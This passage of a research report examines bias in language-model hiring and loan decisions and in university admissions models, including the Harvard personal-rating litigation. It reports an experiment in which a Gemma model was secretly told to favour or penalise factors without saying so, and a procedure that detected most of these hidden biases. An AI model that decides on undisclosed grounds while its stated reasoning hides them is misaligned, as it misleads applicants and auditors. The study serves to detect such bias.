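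| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 2.6–2.7 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 6.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 4.6 |

QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4.0 points, although the job description did not ask for Spanish. In the loan applications, some models favoured formal writing and good English.

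A factor marked with a dash may still have had an effect. The procedure may not have tested it on that model, the result may not have been significant, or the model may have cited the factor too often. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its original answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the procedure dropped many factors for Grok that it kept for other models.

These are net effects, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so they can be far smaller than a flip rate such as 29.6%. If an edit changed 134 of the 1,336 hiring decisions, 87 in the applicant's favour and 47 against, the flip rate would be 10% but the net effect would be 3 percentage points.

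The individual figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval includes zero for a third of the reported effects. The effects' consistent direction is better evidence, although several results come from slightly different edits for the same trait. All the hiring decisions were for one software engineering job, so the preference for women might not hold for other occupations.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure by secretly instructing a Gemma model to favour or penalise 20 factors. The procedure found 85% of these hidden biases and always identified their direction correctly. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the procedure correctly excluded every one. It missed the remaining hidden biases because the program that checks the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial arguments as mentions of the factor.

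### Planting a rating

Arcuschin and colleagues did not add a near-label, such as a first reader's score, to any of the applications. If they had, their procedure might well have discarded it. The procedure drops any factor that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, and a model that reads "overall rating: 9 out of 10" will often give the rating as a reason. Finding nothing with this procedure is therefore no evidence that a model ignores ratings.

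With small changes, the procedure would suit this task well. It already accepts factors proposed by people, so an analyst could add a high rating to one version of each application and a low rating to the other. The analyst would turn off both checks for cited factors and report separately how often the model mentions the rating. Pairing each rating with both strong and weak applications would show whether the other evidence still affects the model's decision.

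The test would also need few applications. With a planned maximum of 1,500 applications and a single factor, $z$ is 1.96, and after 200 applications $z/\sqrt{t_s}$ is 5.37. If the higher rating changed 29 of those 200 decisions in the applicant's favour and none against, McNemar's statistic would be 29, just above the required $5.37^2=28.8$, and testing could stop. The college's best model would change its decision for all 200.

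None of these hiring studies gave a model both a full application and another person's verdict on it, then changed only the verdict. The summary experiment never showed the judge the résumé and the summary together, and the freelancers' reputations came from earlier work. The closest evidence is the experiment that showed language-model judges random prior scores, but those judges were marking short texts, not choosing between applicants.

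### An admissions model without readers' ratings

*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes a conventional model trained on 13,248 applications to a selective American university from 2019–20. The university had used test scores to sort applicants into three pools before staff read the files. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on past decisions could sort them better.

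Its inputs came from the Common Application, the form that applicants complete, and included school grades, intended major, activities, honours and family background. The researchers deliberately left out the main test scores and had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts or the university's own essay questions. They also list no ratings by admissions readers. Leaving those out was right, because the model had to sort the files before anyone read them.

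In a test set of 2,650 applicants, the top pool based on test scores held 1,509 people (57%) and included 82.5% of those later admitted. A pool of the same size chosen by the model included 91.9%. Staff knew the test-score pools and read the top one first, which may have helped applicants in it. If so, the comparison understates the model's advantage.

The researchers then retrained the model on different sets of inputs:

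| Inputs | Admitted students in the top pool |
|---|---|
| Main model | 91.9% |
| Without optional subject tests | 91.9% |
| With the main test scores added | 92.6% |
| Without race, gender, family background and similar details | 87.1% |

The test scores added little to the model, but it did use information about applicants' backgrounds. These results describe decisions made under the rules in place before June 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

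The model was much surer about applicants the university rejected than about those it admitted, whose predicted chances were spread across the whole scale. Lee and colleagues suggest that the final decisions depended on the letters, essays and transcripts that the model lacked. Adding readers' ratings would probably have made up for much of this missing information, because readers had seen those documents. But the improvement in the model's predictions would have come from the readers' judgment, not the model's. Retraining with and without the ratings would measure how much they added, but Lee and colleagues' data did not allow that comparison.

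### The dispute over Harvard's personal rating

Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, accusing it of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The economists Peter Arcidiacono, the group's expert, and David Card, Harvard's expert, both built regression models of the admissions decision. They disagreed over whether the models should include the personal rating, a score that admissions readers give for qualities such as character, leadership and self-confidence.

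A simplified model shows why the choice matters. Let $A$ be 1 for an Asian American applicant and 0 for a white one, and compare applicants whose other recorded details are the same. Let $Q$ stand for personal qualities that readers can see in the file but the database does not record. The personal rating $P$ and the strength of the case for admission $Y$ are

$$P=Q+\alpha A,\qquad Y=\gamma P+\beta A.$$

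Here $\alpha$ is any racial bias in the rating, $\beta$ is any further bias in the decision, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the rating. A regression that includes $P$ estimates $\beta$. If the regression leaves out $P$, the coefficient on race becomes

$$\beta+\gamma(\alpha+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in $Q$ between the two groups. Leaving the rating out captures the bias in it, but also counts any real difference in personal qualities as bias.

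In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono argues that race affects the personal rating and that the rating "should not be included in the analysis". Among applicants in the top tenth for grades and test scores, 22.2% of Asian Americans received a personal rating of 1 or 2, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, 34.2% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of African Americans. If bias caused the gap, including the rating would hide part of the discrimination the model was supposed to measure.

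In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, Card (2018) replied that the gap could reflect $\delta$, because Arcidiacono's model of the rating lacked the personal essay, the full text of the recommendation letters and some interviewers' comments, all of which readers used. Card also accused Arcidiacono of a double standard. Arcidiacono attributed Asian American applicants' unexplained advantages in the academic and extracurricular ratings to strengths missing from the data, but attributed their unexplained disadvantage in the personal rating to bias.

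Card's objection weakens the inference from the gap to bias, but it does not show that the rating was fair. The gap gives only the sum $\alpha+\delta$, and no regression on the same records can separate the two terms without a further assumption about $Q$. The court said that a model should generally exclude variables that race itself affects, because they absorb part of the effect of race, but that excluding them can also remove relevant information.

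The choice affected the result. Both experts found a negative coefficient for Asian American applicants, but it was statistically significant only in Arcidiacono's model. The models also differed in ways other than the rating. The Harvard Crimson's *Data Could Decide the Harvard Admissions Trial. Here’s How and Why* (2018) notes that Card included groups such as recruited athletes and the children of alumni. He also used parents' occupations and modelled each year separately.

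The district court upheld Harvard's programme in October 2019 (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard College admissions process upheld*, 2019), but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2023. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom continued the analysis in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), using data made public in the case.

The experts wanted to estimate the effect of race on past decisions. A college that wants a second opinion on its applicants has a different reason to leave the rating out. The rating is the reader's opinion, which the college already has, so this reason applies even if Card was right and the rating was fair.

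If Arcidiacono was right, a model that follows the rating would also pass on the reader's bias, and a common kind of audit would miss it. Suppose an analyst changes the name on an application to suggest another race but leaves the rating unchanged. A model that copies the rating will give the same answer both times. The edit measures only the direct effect of race, $\beta$, and not the bias in the rating, $\alpha$. To detect that bias, the analyst would have to give the two versions to readers who had not seen the application and compare their ratings.
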